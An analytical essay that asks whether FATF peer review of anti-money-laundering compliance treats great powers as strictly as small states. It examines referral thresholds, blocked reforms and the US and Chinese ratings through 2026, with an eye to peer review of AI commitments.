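# Whether International Peer Review Treats Powerful States as Strictly as Weak Ones

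## How peer review between governments works and what equal treatment would mean

In international peer review, governments examine how well one of them complies with a shared standard. A small group of experts from other states usually does the examining, with help from a permanent secretariat, and the whole membership then discusses the result. No court enforces the findings, so the pressure to comply comes from publicity, from having to answer colleagues' questions, and in some bodies from a penalty such as being placed on a public list. Governments review each other this way on money laundering, human rights, trade policy, nuclear safety and many other subjects.

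Critics have long complained that peer review between governments is more lenient towards powerful states. They say a small state that fails a review may lose banking business, while a great power with the same failings gets a polite report. Any proposal to use peer review for commitments on advanced AI has to address this complaint, because the main states under review would be the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

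The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best-documented example. The G7 group of large economies set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also targets the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. Maslen (2023), in *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, counted 39 members: 37 countries and territories, most of them rich, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Most other states take part through nine regional bodies, which review their own members using much the same procedure. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

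### One evaluation from start to finish

The FATF calls its peer review a mutual evaluation. A complete one takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's plain-language guide, *Mutual Evaluations*. The detailed timetable is in the Procedures, a rulebook that the FATF (2024) updated in October 2024 and has amended since. The plenary, the meeting of all members, decides the order in which countries are evaluated, based mainly on the age of each country's last report, and then on risk and the size of the economy and the financial sector.

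The FATF's president appoints the assessors from experts governments nominate, and the assessed country has no say in the choice. A team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement specialist. They must disclose conflicts of interest and work impartially. But most come from other member governments, and the selection criteria in the FATF's Procedures include an ability to communicate "with diplomatic sensitivity".

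The written stage begins about seven months before the team travels. The country submits its laws and regulations, and later its evidence of results, while other members report how well it has cooperated with their authorities. The burden of proof is on the country to show that its system works. This will be easier for a government with plenty of trained staff.

The on-site visit typically takes 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them filled with meetings. The assessors meet with ministries, police, supervisors and banks, and they can ask to meet private firms without government officials present. Before leaving, they give the country a written summary of their preliminary findings.

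At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary debate. The assessors write a first draft with proposed ratings, the country has four weeks to comment, and the assessors revise. Outside reviewers, generally three, check the second draft against the standard and against earlier reports, but they have no power to change it. The assessors and the country then meet face to face to settle what disagreements they can. All of this is confidential, so if a powerful government pressured the assessors, outsiders would have little chance of seeing it.

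The draft goes to all members six weeks before the plenary. A working group picks out the main points of dispute, usually five and never more than seven, and the plenary spends three or four hours on the report. It decides by consensus, which means a proposal fails if members maintain their objection. Bodies differ on how many objections it takes; Maslen reads the FATF's rule as giving every member a de facto veto. The assessors' grade stands unless there is consensus to change it among the members other than the assessed country, which has no vote. A single ally can therefore block a downgrade but cannot secure an upgrade. A state that wants a better grade than it deserves would do best to apply pressure earlier, while the assessors are still writing.

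After the plenary adopts a report, members and regional bodies have two weeks to raise serious quality problems, and then the FATF publishes it. The February 2026 plenary adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore, for publication in April and May (FATF, 2026, *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 11-13 February 2026*).

### The ratings and the lists

Each report contains two sets of grades. The technical compliance ratings show whether the required laws and powers exist, with one grade for each of the 40 FATF Recommendations. The effectiveness ratings show whether the system works in practice, with one grade for each of 11 goals that the FATF calls Immediate Outcomes.

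| Technical compliance | Meaning | Effectiveness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | The country achieves the outcome to a very large extent |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | To a large extent |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | To some extent |
| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Negligibly or not at all |

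Beneficial owners are the real people who ultimately own or control a company or trust. A country may earn a good technical rating for an exemplary law that requires companies to name them, even though its police can hardly ever find out who they are. The FATF now emphasises results, as its overview page *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains. This probably makes the effectiveness grades more informative, but it also leaves more room for favour or prejudice, because results are harder to judge than statutes.

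A country's ratings determine the type of follow-up. A country with good ratings goes into regular follow-up and reports on its own progress after about three years. One with significant deficiencies goes into enhanced follow-up, in which experts from other members check its progress. If the country makes too little progress, the FATF can send a high-level mission, issue a critical statement and eventually consider suspending its membership. Enhanced follow-up is separate from the grey list.

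Countries are considered for the FATF's lists through its International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), a committee that takes over countries whose ratings fall below numerical thresholds. A country under active review normally gets a year to fix the worst faults, or two years if it is a least developed country. If faults remain, the committee works out an action plan with the country and asks for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined it in February 2026.

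The black list is for high-risk jurisdictions against which the FATF calls on others to act. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea and Myanmar as its members at the end of October 2026. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

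The Kimberley Process is a looser body with a narrower purpose. Governments launched it in 2003 to keep out of trade conflict diamonds, which are rough diamonds that rebel movements sell to fund wars against legitimate governments. Participants agree to certify every shipment of rough diamonds and to trade only with one another, so a suspended country loses its lawful export market. Teams from governments, the diamond industry and civil society make review visits and report back. Industry and civil society attend as observers, but only governments make decisions, again by consensus. Reviewers do not grade countries on a fixed scale, as the FATF does, and disputes tend to be about whether a country complies at all and whether its exports should stop.

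### Four questions about equal treatment

The FATF's Procedures commit all its assessments to "equality of treatment" and a "level playing field". Those phrases could mean at least four things, and a review body might do well on one and badly on another. Two invented countries, a great power called Magna and a small island economy called Parva, help to distinguish these meanings.

Even when reviewers follow the rules, a standard can favor strong states through what it leaves out. Suppose it covers the agents who set up companies for foreigners, which is Parva's main trade, but not lawyers, through whom most of Magna's dirty money passes. Reviewers would then examine Parva's chief weakness and never look at Magna's. It therefore matters who writes the standard. Some of the literature that Maslen surveys argues that higher-income countries still largely drive the FATF's agenda, though she warns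 that this literature is small and that the FATF works mostly in private.

One test of equal treatment is whether the same facts earn the same rating. Suppose a third of the companies on each country's register name no beneficial owner. The assessors grade Parva partially compliant but Magna largely compliant, because Magna's police can ask the banks who the owners are. The higher grade may be favouritism, or it may be justified if the banks do answer. The Methodology that the FATF (2022) adopted for the current round makes the comparison harder. It holds all countries to one universal standard, but it also instructs assessors to give more weight to whatever is riskiest and most important in the country they are assessing. A gap in the company register should therefore count for more in a country that sells companies to the whole world. So two countries can have identical statutes and still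 not present the same facts.

Countries with identical grades can still face different consequences. Suppose Magna and Parva fail by the same margin, get a year to improve, and don't. Parva goes on the public list. In Magna's case, a few members insist that reform is under way, the plenary cannot agree, and the decision is postponed to the next meeting and then postponed again. Under the FATF's Procedures, a public statement about a country needs consensus, and when the plenary cannot agree on a disputed point in an ICRG review, the status quo stands. Deadlock therefore tends to keep a country off the list if it is not yet on it. It also keeps a listed country on the list, so a state with determined enemies could meet all its obligations and still have trouble getting off.

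The same consequence can harm one country more than another. If both countries are put on the grey list, one of the two foreign banks that Parva depends on for dollar payments may close the accounts to avoid the extra checks, leaving importers to wait weeks for their goods. Magna issues a currency that banks everywhere need, so they fill in the extra forms and keep doing business with Magna.

The grey list carries no official sanctions, and the FATF does not ask for extra checks on the countries it names. Any damage comes from banks and investors, and researchers disagree about how large it is. U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a review of the research, cites a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper in which Kida and Paetzold estimate that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a listing. It also reports that Mariani and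 Nel, a year later, found no evidence that capital flows shrank in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after their listings. The effect is hard to measure partly because, as Delport notes in the same review, investors may already have been wary of these countries for the reasons that led to the listing. Any such estimate also comes only from countries that the FATF has listed. It has never grey-listed the United States or China, so there is no direct measurement of how a listing would affect either of them.

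### Three sources of protection

If Magna is treated leniently, its size is only one possible reason. Economic or military power protects a state when other governments fear for their trade, loans or security, or when banks would lose too much money by refusing to do business there. A state of any size that belongs to the deciding body has a say in writing the standard and takes part in every consensus decision. Allies can object on behalf of a state that has neither power nor membership, and under a consensus rule it may need only a few of them.

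In practice the three overlap. According to Maslen, a country qualifies for FATF membership by being strategically important, as indicated by factors such as a large population, a large GDP or a developed banking sector, so weight helps a country gain a seat. The United States has weight, a seat and allies with seats of their own. If someone found that it was treated leniently, they could not tell from that which of the three was the cause.

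States that have one kind of protection without the others are more useful cases. South Africa has a seat in the FATF plenary, but the FATF grey-listed it in 2023. Kuwait is rich but is represented only indirectly, through the Gulf Co-operation Council, and it was also grey-listed. These two cases show that neither a seat nor wealth always protects a state, but they cannot establish how much protection either usually gives.

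The distinction also matters for designing a fairer review. Barring members from decisions about themselves would address the advantage of holding a seat, but it would do nothing about a patron state that objects on a client's behalf, and very little about the influence of economic weight.

### Why average ratings settle so little

A gap between the average ratings of rich and poor states, or of members and non-members, does not by itself show bias, because rich states may comply better. The FATF's Methodology notes that an effective system normally needs political stability, accountable institutions, the rule of law and capable, independent courts, all of which are more common in rich countries. Money also affects compliance more directly. U4 cites a shortage of funds to train staff in financial firms, along with the wide use of cash, among the reasons Senegal struggled to complete its action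 plan.

Under the Methodology, assessors may mention such handicaps as an explanation but may not accept them as an excuse. An honest application of the standard would therefore often give poor states lower grades. Anyone who considers this unfair is objecting to the standard rather than to the assessors.

A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. Suppose a perfect observer could score each country's true compliance out of 100, and call any points that the assessors add out of deference "leniency". Then

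published gap = gap in true compliance + gap in leniency.

Published ratings alone cannot show whether assessors treat states equally, because neither the rating a state deserves nor any bias in its score is public. Suppose a powerful state, Magna, deserves 70 and a weak one, Parva, deserves 50. If assessors publish those ratings, the 20-point gap contains no bias. But if Magna deserves 50 and Parva 60, and assessors give Magna ten points it has not earned, both are rated 60 despite unequal treatment.

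Rich states may not always comply better than poor ones. The largest financial centres handle the most money, including dirty money, so a system that would suffice for Parva may be inadequate for Magna. To detect leniency, a researcher needs either a measure of compliance that does not come from the reviewers, or pairs of reports in which the assessors describe much the same facts but award different grades.

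## The rules that decide which countries are put on the FATF grey list

Even if assessors graded every country fairly, the grey list could still consist mainly of weak states, because bad grades do not automatically lead to listing. The FATF compares each country's grades with a few numerical tests. It refers countries that fail these tests to the ICRG, the committee that recommends listings, and leaves the rest to ordinary follow-up. The tests therefore determine which kinds of shortcomings can lead to listing.

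### The referral tests

FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists four ways a country could fail in the fourth round of evaluations, the one before the current round. On the technical side, a country failed if 20 or more of its 40 grades were partially compliant or non-compliant, or if it had such grades on three or more of the "big six" Recommendations. Recommendations 3 and 5 require countries to make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, and Recommendation 6 requires sanctions against terrorists. Recommendation 10 covers banks' checks on customers, 11 covers record-keeping, and 20 covers reports of suspicious transactions.

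A country failed on effectiveness if nine or more of the 11 outcomes were rated low or moderate, with at least two rated low. It also failed if six or more were rated low. Failing any one of the four tests was enough for referral.

For the fifth round, which began in 2024, the FATF lowered the threshold for weak technical grades from 20 to 15 and left the other tests unchanged.

| What the FATF counts | Fourth round | Fifth round |
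|---|---|---|
| Weak technical grades, out of 40 | 20 or more | 15 or more |
| Weak grades among the big six | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate, out of 11 | 9 or more, with at least 2 low | Same |
| Outcomes rated low, out of 11 | 6 or more | Same |

The fifth-round figures come from the October 2024 text of the Procedures, which the FATF (2022) adopted in March 2022 and last amended in June 2026.

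A country that has improved its formal rules can still return to the grey list because of poor effectiveness grades. Panama left the list in February 2016 and went back on it in June 2019, after an evaluation of how well its system worked. Tom Keatinge, who directs the Centre for Finance and Security at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, recounts the case in *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*.

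### From referral to the list

During its year of observation, a country under active review works through its key recommended actions, the most important changes its evaluation calls for. One of four regional groups within the ICRG then judges whether the country has addressed each action fully, largely, partly or not at all. If the group agrees that the country has fully or largely addressed them all, it proposes ending the review. If the group cannot agree on that, the country stays under review and the group draws up a revised plan with deadlines.

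The FATF lists a country after the country has committed to the revised plan and the plenary has adopted it. The public statement requires consensus, so a country with allies in the plenary is best protected at this last step, which is also the one that matters most to banks.

About a year after a listed country makes its commitment, the ICRG reviews its overall progress. If the country has missed its deadlines on most of the actions, or has stopped cooperating, the rules provide for the FATF to ask governments, in a separate statement, to have their banks make extra checks. If the failures continue, the FATF can call for countermeasures. To get off the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and then host a team of at least five reviewers, normally for two days. The reviewers confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government means to keep them.

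### Review by nomination

Some countries come under review without failing any of the four tests. Under the FATF's rules, a country is also subject to review if it belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body, or if it does not allow timely publication of its evaluation.

Any delegation to the FATF or a regional body can also nominate a country if it has "direct and specific knowledge" of one of several problems: the country appears to pose a substantial risk, its laws fall short of important parts of the standard, it has seriously weakened its laws since its last evaluation, or it consistently fails to help foreign investigators. The delegation writes to the secretariat at least a month before the ICRG meets and supplies evidence, such as concrete cases. If the ICRG recommends the nomination and the plenary adopts it, the country goes into active review with no observation period.

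In principle, members could use this route against a great power with a single serious fault. But a nomination changes the status quo, so it fails if enough members keep objecting. The nominating delegation must also be willing to quarrel with the country it names, which is hard for a small state that depends on that country for trade or security. By early 2023 members had used the route only once, against Pakistan, which has no seat in the plenary.

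A milder procedure applies when a country has significantly weakened its system since its evaluation, for example by repealing an important law. The plenary may ask the country to report on the damage, but does not have to.

### Many moderate gaps and one grave gap

Suppose the FATF has just evaluated two invented countries, a great power called Magna and a small island economy called Parva. Parva has passed all the laws the standard requires, but 16 of them have moderate faults, such as fines that are too small or a casino supervisor with no power to inspect. Magna's laws are good with one large exception. Anyone can set up a company there without naming the owner, and the police can rarely find out who it is.

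| | Parva | Magna | Fifth-round test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak technical grades | 16, all partially compliant | 3, one of them non-compliant | 15 |
| Weak grades among the big six | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Outcomes low or moderate | 7, none of them low | 4, one of them low | 9, with at least 2 low |
| Outcomes low | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Result | Referred to the ICRG | Not referred | |

The FATF refers Parva because of its 16 weak grades but does not refer Magna, although a launderer would surely find Magna more useful. Magna's anonymous companies can open accounts and buy property in one of the world's largest economies, while Parva's small fines do little to help a launderer.

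This happens because the technical tests count the number of weak grades, and a partially compliant grade counts the same as a non-compliant one. A country with 15 partially compliant grades therefore fails, while a country with 14 non-compliant grades passes the technical tests as long as no more than two of the 14 are among the big six.

The effectiveness tests can give equally odd results. A country rated low on five outcomes, moderate on three and substantial on three passes, because only eight of its outcomes are low or moderate and only five are low. But a country rated low on two, moderate on seven and substantial on two fails. If a low grade earns no points, a moderate grade 1 and a substantial grade 2, the first country has 9 points and the second has 11. A country rated moderate on ten outcomes and low on the eleventh would also pass, since the FATF refers a country only if it has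 at least two low grades.

Cutting the technical threshold from 20 to 15 did not address any of this. Parva, with 16 weak grades, would have avoided review under the old threshold but is reviewed under the new one. The change makes no difference to Magna.

Magna still faces enhanced follow-up, because one low outcome or one non-compliant grade is enough to trigger it, but this process is much slower than Parva's. Parva could be on the grey list about 16 months after its observation period starts, following 12 months of observation and a report to the next meeting, if its financial sector is big enough for active review. Magna has about three years before it must show results. If it fails to show them, the FATF sends a high-level mission within six months and can then issue a formal statement that Magna is insufficiently in compliance, nearly four years after the evaluation.

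Under these rules, a country with one grave gap would escape referral and a country with 16 moderate gaps would face it, however powerful either was. The tests favour powerful states only if those states tend to have few but serious gaps while weak states have many smaller ones. Giles Thomson, who led Britain's delegation to the FATF, described something close to this pattern at an industry event in London in about 2020. He said that the FATF dealt well with countries whose systems were weak throughout but put too little pressure on those with major problems in one or two areas. He said that several fairly large countries did not regulate all the non-financial businesses that the standard covers, which include lawyers and estate agents, and showed no sign of starting. He doubted that the FATF had any real means of making them do so.

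### The reforms that members blocked

The FATF had a chance to close this gap in a strategic review of its procedures that began in 2019. Most of the public information about the bargaining comes from three people familiar with it, who spoke anonymously to the trade press in January 2023.

By their account, the more far-reaching proposal would have made a single low grade on any of the 11 outcomes grounds for referral, and grounds for grey-listing if the country had not fixed the problem within 12 months. At least initially, the rule would have applied only to the FATF's own member countries. Britain and several of the regional bodies supported the proposal.

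The United States would have come under review in 2016 for failing to collect and share information on beneficial owners. Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia would also have qualified, for failings such as too few money-laundering prosecutions and weak enforcement of sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Supporters argued that a fairly small fault in a major economy can do more harm than a broken system in a small one. In an example with invented figures, $1 trillion a year passes through Magna, and 1% of it ($10 billion) slips past the controls because of the gap in company ownership. Only $20 billion a year passes through Parva, and its many faults let 10% of it ($2 billion) slip past. Magna lets through five times as much money as Parva, although the share it misses is a tenth of Parva's.

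Supporters also hoped to make the list more legitimate. One of the three people said that officials from developing countries, when told to put money-laundering controls ahead of food or electricity, often asked why no FATF insiders were on the list. A rule for members alone would have treated countries unequally by holding members to a stricter test than non-members. Supporters wanted this to prove that members were willing to accept a higher standard.

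A more modest proposal would have added Recommendations 24 and 25, which require the authorities to have accurate information on who owns companies and who stands behind trusts, to the big six, so that weak grades on any three of the eight would lead to referral. Magna would not have been referred, because even with weak grades on both ownership Recommendations it would have had only two. The change would have affected countries that were weak on ownership and also on something more basic, many of them probably poorer states outside the FATF. One of the three people put technical compliance on beneficial ownership at only 50% after 20 years of effort.

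Both proposals failed. By this account, three or four objections are enough in practice to block a proposal, which is somewhat more than the single veto Maslen describes but still few. One of the three said the countries opposing the single-grade rule seemed to be acting out of self-interest. Another said several of the members that the ownership change would have affected had rejected it outright.

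At least two of the three wanted reform, so the charge of self-interest comes largely from the losing side. Their account also gives some of the opponents' reasons, which were reasonable. Some delegations did not think the two ownership Recommendations belonged together, and they feared that a longer list would make the original six seem less important. The published Procedures confirm that there are still six core Recommendations and that one low grade still leads only to enhanced follow-up, but they don't show members' motives. Members debate such changes in private. Defenders of closed meetings argue that privacy allows candour, but RUSI's *Opening the Door* (2026) finds no evidence that secrecy has helped the FATF evaluate countries better.

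The account does not name the members that objected, so it gives no basis for saying that the United States or China blocked either plan. Austria was among the countries that the single-grade rule would have caught. It is not a great power, but it has a seat in the plenary, as the United States and China do. The episode is therefore better evidence that members protect themselves than that large states do. Keatinge points out that only a fraction of the countries subject to the standards have any say in writing them, and the same is true of the referral tests.

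The review did tighten some rules that apply to members. It lowered the technical threshold to 15, made it easier for a country to fall into enhanced follow-up, and cut the time allowed for fixing the main problems from five years to three. Members were evidently willing to accept closer supervision by their peers, but some rejected a rule that could put them on a public list for one bad grade.

### The case for the existing tests

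The tests have a reasonable rationale. The Procedures reserve the ICRG for countries whose systems need "fundamental improvements" and enhanced follow-up for members that need "major improvements". A country with one gap can often make up for it elsewhere. If Magna keeps no record of company owners but its banks check their customers carefully and its prosecutors are competent, an investigator still has somewhere to start. Where the banks, the police and the courts are all weak, no part of the system can make up for the others. A public warning about the whole country therefore suits a country that is weak throughout better than one with a single gap.

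This argument holds only to the extent that a country's strengths make up for its weaknesses. The FATF says it publishes its lists because criminals get around strong controls by going where controls are weak. The same is true within a country, where a launderer with an anonymous company may never face the competent prosecutor. Whether Magna's banks make up for its missing register is a question of fact, but the referral tests don't require anyone to answer it.

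A rule that depended on one grade would also have given every member with one bad outcome a strong reason to press the assessors to change a low grade to moderate while the report was still in draft. The rule's supporters may have underrated this drawback. A country with 14 or 15 weak technical grades already has such a reason, but the rule would have given one to many more countries. Some of the low grades that the reform relied on might then have become moderate.

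The FATF also answers the charge of bias by pointing to how it chooses which failing countries to examine first. In the fourth round it gave priority to countries with larger financial sectors, such as those with $5 billion or more in financial assets. Members did not agree to change that figure in the strategic review, but they kept discussing it, and in October 2024 the FATF (2024) announced a new rule. A country that fails the referral tests now goes into active review if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if it has more than $10 billion in broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy. The others wait in the "ICRG pool" and report to their own regional body, though the ICRG can take up their cases at any time.

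Elisa de Anda Madrazo, the Mexican FATF president at the time, explained the change in *FATF's new president discusses priorities, next round of evaluations*, an interview with ACAMS, a professional association for anti-money-laundering specialists. She said the FATF wanted to take account of some countries' low capacity and to concentrate on faults that endanger the global financial system. It expects the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round.

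The announcement and the October 2024 Procedures set different tests for the least developed countries, a United Nations category. According to the announcement, such a country avoids active review unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Under the Procedures, one with more than $10 billion in broad money goes into the pool instead of active review only if the ICRG reaches consensus that it does not pose a significant risk. Because the committee decides by consensus, a determined friend could keep the country out of review under the announced version, while a determined opponent could keep it in under the Procedures. The Procedures are more lenient on timing, since they give a least developed country under active review two years of observation by default, which the announcement mentions only as a possibility.

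The change is a real relief for poor countries, but it does much less to bring large economies under scrutiny, because it applies only to countries that have already failed the referral tests. Every large economy was far above the old $5 billion mark, so the FATF would have given priority to any that failed. The new rule can bring forward only countries with very small financial sectors that the old one left out, such as a rich microstate with three banks. If some of the small countries drop out, large economies will make up a bigger share of those under review, but Magna, with its one low grade, is no closer to the list than before. When the FATF announced the rule, Keatinge welcomed its attention to risk in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), but wanted higher standards for the financial centres that still handle illicit money.

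It is too early to judge the new tests by their results. At its June 2026 plenary the FATF (2026) adopted fifth-round reports on Canada and Türkiye. Any member that failed the tests at that meeting would have until June 2027 to fix its shortcomings, and the FATF could not list it on the basis of its grades until October 2027.

By then Thomson will be well into his two-year term as FATF president, which began on 1 July 2026. He has complained that the FATF had no hold over large countries with one or two major problems, and he now chairs the body that could give it that hold. But the priorities the FATF (2026) published when he took office are fraud, risk-based supervision and information sharing, not the referral tests. He also could not change the tests alone, since a new rule would need consensus among the members. Changing them mid-round would also mean judging countries evaluated later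 by different tests from those used for countries evaluated earlier.

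## The FATF's ratings of the United States and China

A country with a strong system and one or two grave gaps can pass the referral tests, and the United States comes close to fitting that description. FATF assessors have evaluated it three times since 2006, each time praising its pursuit of criminals and rating it poorly on company ownership. China's system had more weaknesses when the FATF evaluated it in 2019, and China came within one grade of referral to the ICRG.

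Since it began grading effectiveness, the FATF has rated the United States twice and China once.

| Immediate Outcome | United States, 2016 | China, 2019 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding of risk, coordination | Substantial | Substantial | High or substantial |
| 2. International cooperation | Substantial | Moderate | High or substantial |
| 3. Supervision | Moderate | Moderate | High or substantial |
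| 4. Preventive measures by firms | Moderate | Low | Low |
| 5. Ownership of companies and trusts | Low | Low | Low |
| 6. Use of financial intelligence | Substantial | Moderate | High or substantial |
| 7. Money-laundering prosecutions | Substantial | Moderate | High or substantial |
| 8. Confiscation | High | Substantial | High or substantial |
| 9. Terrorist-financing prosecutions | High | Substantial | High or substantial |
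| 10. Sanctions against terrorist financing | High | Low | High or substantial |
| 11. Sanctions against weapons proliferation | High | Low | High or substantial |

The 2016 grades come from FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016). The 2026 grades come from *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece by a writer on offshore finance who quotes the new report at length. Pycraft names the two outcomes with low grades but doesn't specify which of the other nine were graded high and which substantial.

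The American grade on Outcome 4 fell from moderate to low, but the two grades do not measure the same thing. In the fourth round, Outcome 3 covered the supervision of every kind of firm, and Outcome 4 covered the precautions those firms took. For the fifth round the FATF divided the two outcomes by sector, so that Outcome 3 covers banks and other financial firms, and Outcome 4 covers lawyers, accountants, estate agents and other non-financial businesses. In 2016 well-supervised American banks raised both grades, whereas the new Outcome 4 grade covers the unregulated professions without the banks.

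### Company ownership in the United States, 2006 to 2016

Americans form companies by registering with a state, and the states generally do not ask who the real owner is. The FATF's 2006 *Mutual Evaluation of the United States* rated the country non-compliant on this point but was otherwise complimentary. Its major findings include that the United States has a comprehensive legal framework for prosecuting money launderers and vigorously seizes criminals' assets.

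The gap remained ten years later. Assessors who visited in January and February 2016 credited US authorities with more than 1,200 money-laundering convictions a year and with confiscating over $4.4 billion in 2014. They rated four outcomes high, but they rated Outcome 5 low and found the United States non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which deals with the ownership of companies.

The other three non-compliant grades, on Recommendations 22, 23 and 28, concerned non-financial businesses. American law placed minimal duties on lawyers, accountants, estate agents and the agents who set up companies. The FATF wrote in its summary that "fundamental improvements are needed in these areas". The Procedures also use the phrase "fundamental improvements" to describe what is needed in countries that should be referred to the ICRG, but there it applies to a country's whole system.

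Reactions to these grades differed. The Justice Department stressed that the United States had earned high ratings "in an unprecedented four areas", though it also listed the two moderate ratings and the low one. Hamblin (2016), a trade journalist, complained in *FATF glosses over Delaware once more* that the FATF had again portrayed the country as largely compliant even though Delaware was one of the easiest places in the world to set up an untraceable company. He added that the assessors came largely from America's "five eye" intelligence allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand).

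Hamblin has a point about the tone of the summary, which opens by calling the American system "well-developed and robust", but his charge does not fit the grades. On company ownership, the assessors gave the United States the lowest grade on both scales, "low" for effectiveness and "non-compliant" for technical compliance. The assessors' nationality gives them an opportunity to be lenient, but that alone does not show that they were.

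### Two upgrades

A country in enhanced follow-up can ask for a better technical grade after changing its laws. The United States first did so in its third follow-up report, for Recommendation 10, which covers banks' checks on their customers. The 2016 assessors had graded the country partially compliant, mainly because banks did not have to find out who owned the companies that opened accounts. The Customer Due Diligence Rule, a Treasury regulation, required them to do so from May 2018. An official of Singapore's monetary authority and a lawyer from the New Zealand police examined the request, and the FATF raised the grade to largely compliant in March 2020.

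The two experts' analysis in FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2020) contains several judgements that could have gone the other way. Investment advisers still had no direct anti-money-laundering duties under American law. The experts gave this gap less weight because few known laundering cases involved advisers, and because more than 54% of advisers already carried out the checks through affiliated firms. The checks through affiliates are a fair reason, but the shortage of known cases is a weaker one, since a profession with no duty to report suspicious customers will not reveal many cases.

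The experts also reviewed virtual currencies. American inspectors had examined only 30% of registered providers since 2014, and money transmitters had to check an occasional customer's identity only above $3,000, while the FATF standard sets the threshold at $1,000. The experts wrote that low risk did not clearly justify the higher figure. They left the grade at largely compliant because the country met or mostly met most of the new criteria. On United Nations sanctions against weapons proliferation, the United States had previously applied 90% of the listings promptly and now covered about 93%, and its grade also stayed at largely compliant.

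These ratings are consistent with the FATF's Methodology, under which assessors are supposed to weigh each gap by the risk it creates. A rating of "largely compliant" can therefore cover a wide range of gaps, and only a comparison with how assessors treat identical gaps in a small country would show whether these ratings were generous.

The second upgrade followed a much bigger legal change, the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted over President Trump's veto in January 2021. The Act required companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owned or controlled them. FinCEN's first rule covered tens of millions of domestic and foreign entities, and reporting began on 1 January 2024.

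On 26 March 2024 the FATF raised the United States' grade on Recommendation 24 by two steps, from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its report *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the upgrade was based partly on the Act and the rule for banks. Companies had been reporting for less than three months, and most existing ones had until the end of the year to file. The FATF bases technical grades on the law rather than its results, so it could reasonably award this one that early.

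In 2020 the FATF said a later assessment would look at progress in practice and might re-rate effectiveness. But the March 2024 table in FATF's *United States* still has the 2016 effectiveness grades, including the low one on ownership. By then, five of the country's technical grades were partially compliant and three were non-compliant.

### The exemption of domestic companies

In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all domestic companies from reporting. On 11 August 2026 it announced a final rule that included limited changes and made the exemption permanent. The rule took effect three days later. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States now have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Even these companies do not have to name any owner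 who is a US person.

FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the interim rule, and it now plans to delete the information about US persons. Many commenters on the interim rule had asked for this, and FinCEN cited privacy, information security and public trust. It has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of the exempted companies' reports. Pycraft notes that the public could comment on that request until 30 November 2026, the day before the FATF published its new evaluation.

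Throughout this period, the FATF's grade on Recommendation 24 stayed at largely compliant. The FATF had said that the United States would next report on its progress in the fifth-round evaluation, so for about 20 months the published grade was based on a law that no longer applied to American companies. A government that improves its law has good reason to request a better grade quickly, but nobody has the same incentive to request a worse one. A member that requested a lower grade for the United States would be starting a dispute with the American government.

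### The December 2026 evaluation

The FATF (2026) carried out the new evaluation jointly with its regional bodies for the Asia-Pacific and the Caribbean. The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March 2026, the plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December. The United States was compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations and received weak technical grades on the other ten, the same number as in 2016. It was rated partially compliant on both ownership Recommendations, 24 for companies and 25 for trusts.

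The assessors judged the law as it stood in March, under the interim rule. They found that reporting did not cover domestic companies, left out American owners of foreign ones, and included no checks on whether the information was true. They estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, compared with the 32 million the original rule was meant to cover. Pycraft quotes them as writing that the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower rule was proportionate to the risks.

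The assessors accepted that American investigators can find out who really owns a company in complex cases. But the information is scattered and slow to obtain, so the authorities cannot do this systematically when companies turn up in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion. On Outcome 4, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company service providers are still not subject to comprehensive obligations, much as in 2016.

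The FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to complete a list of key recommended actions. One is to remove the exemption for reporting on US persons. FinCEN had made that exemption permanent in August, after the assessors' visit and two months before the plenary. A footnote in the report mentions the August rule and the planned deletion of data, but the recommended actions do not address the deletion.

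The FATF tightened Recommendation 24 in 2022, and assessors apply the tighter version only in the fifth round, so part of the fall from largely to partially compliant may come from the stricter standard. The rise from non-compliant in 2016 also has a good explanation, because neither the states nor the banks had to identify owners then, and now the banks do.

Even that improvement may shrink. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three key changes to the bank rule that FinCEN proposed in November 2026, including one to how often banks must collect ownership information. The changes are only proposed, but they would alter the rule that led to the 2020 upgrade and supported the 2024 one.

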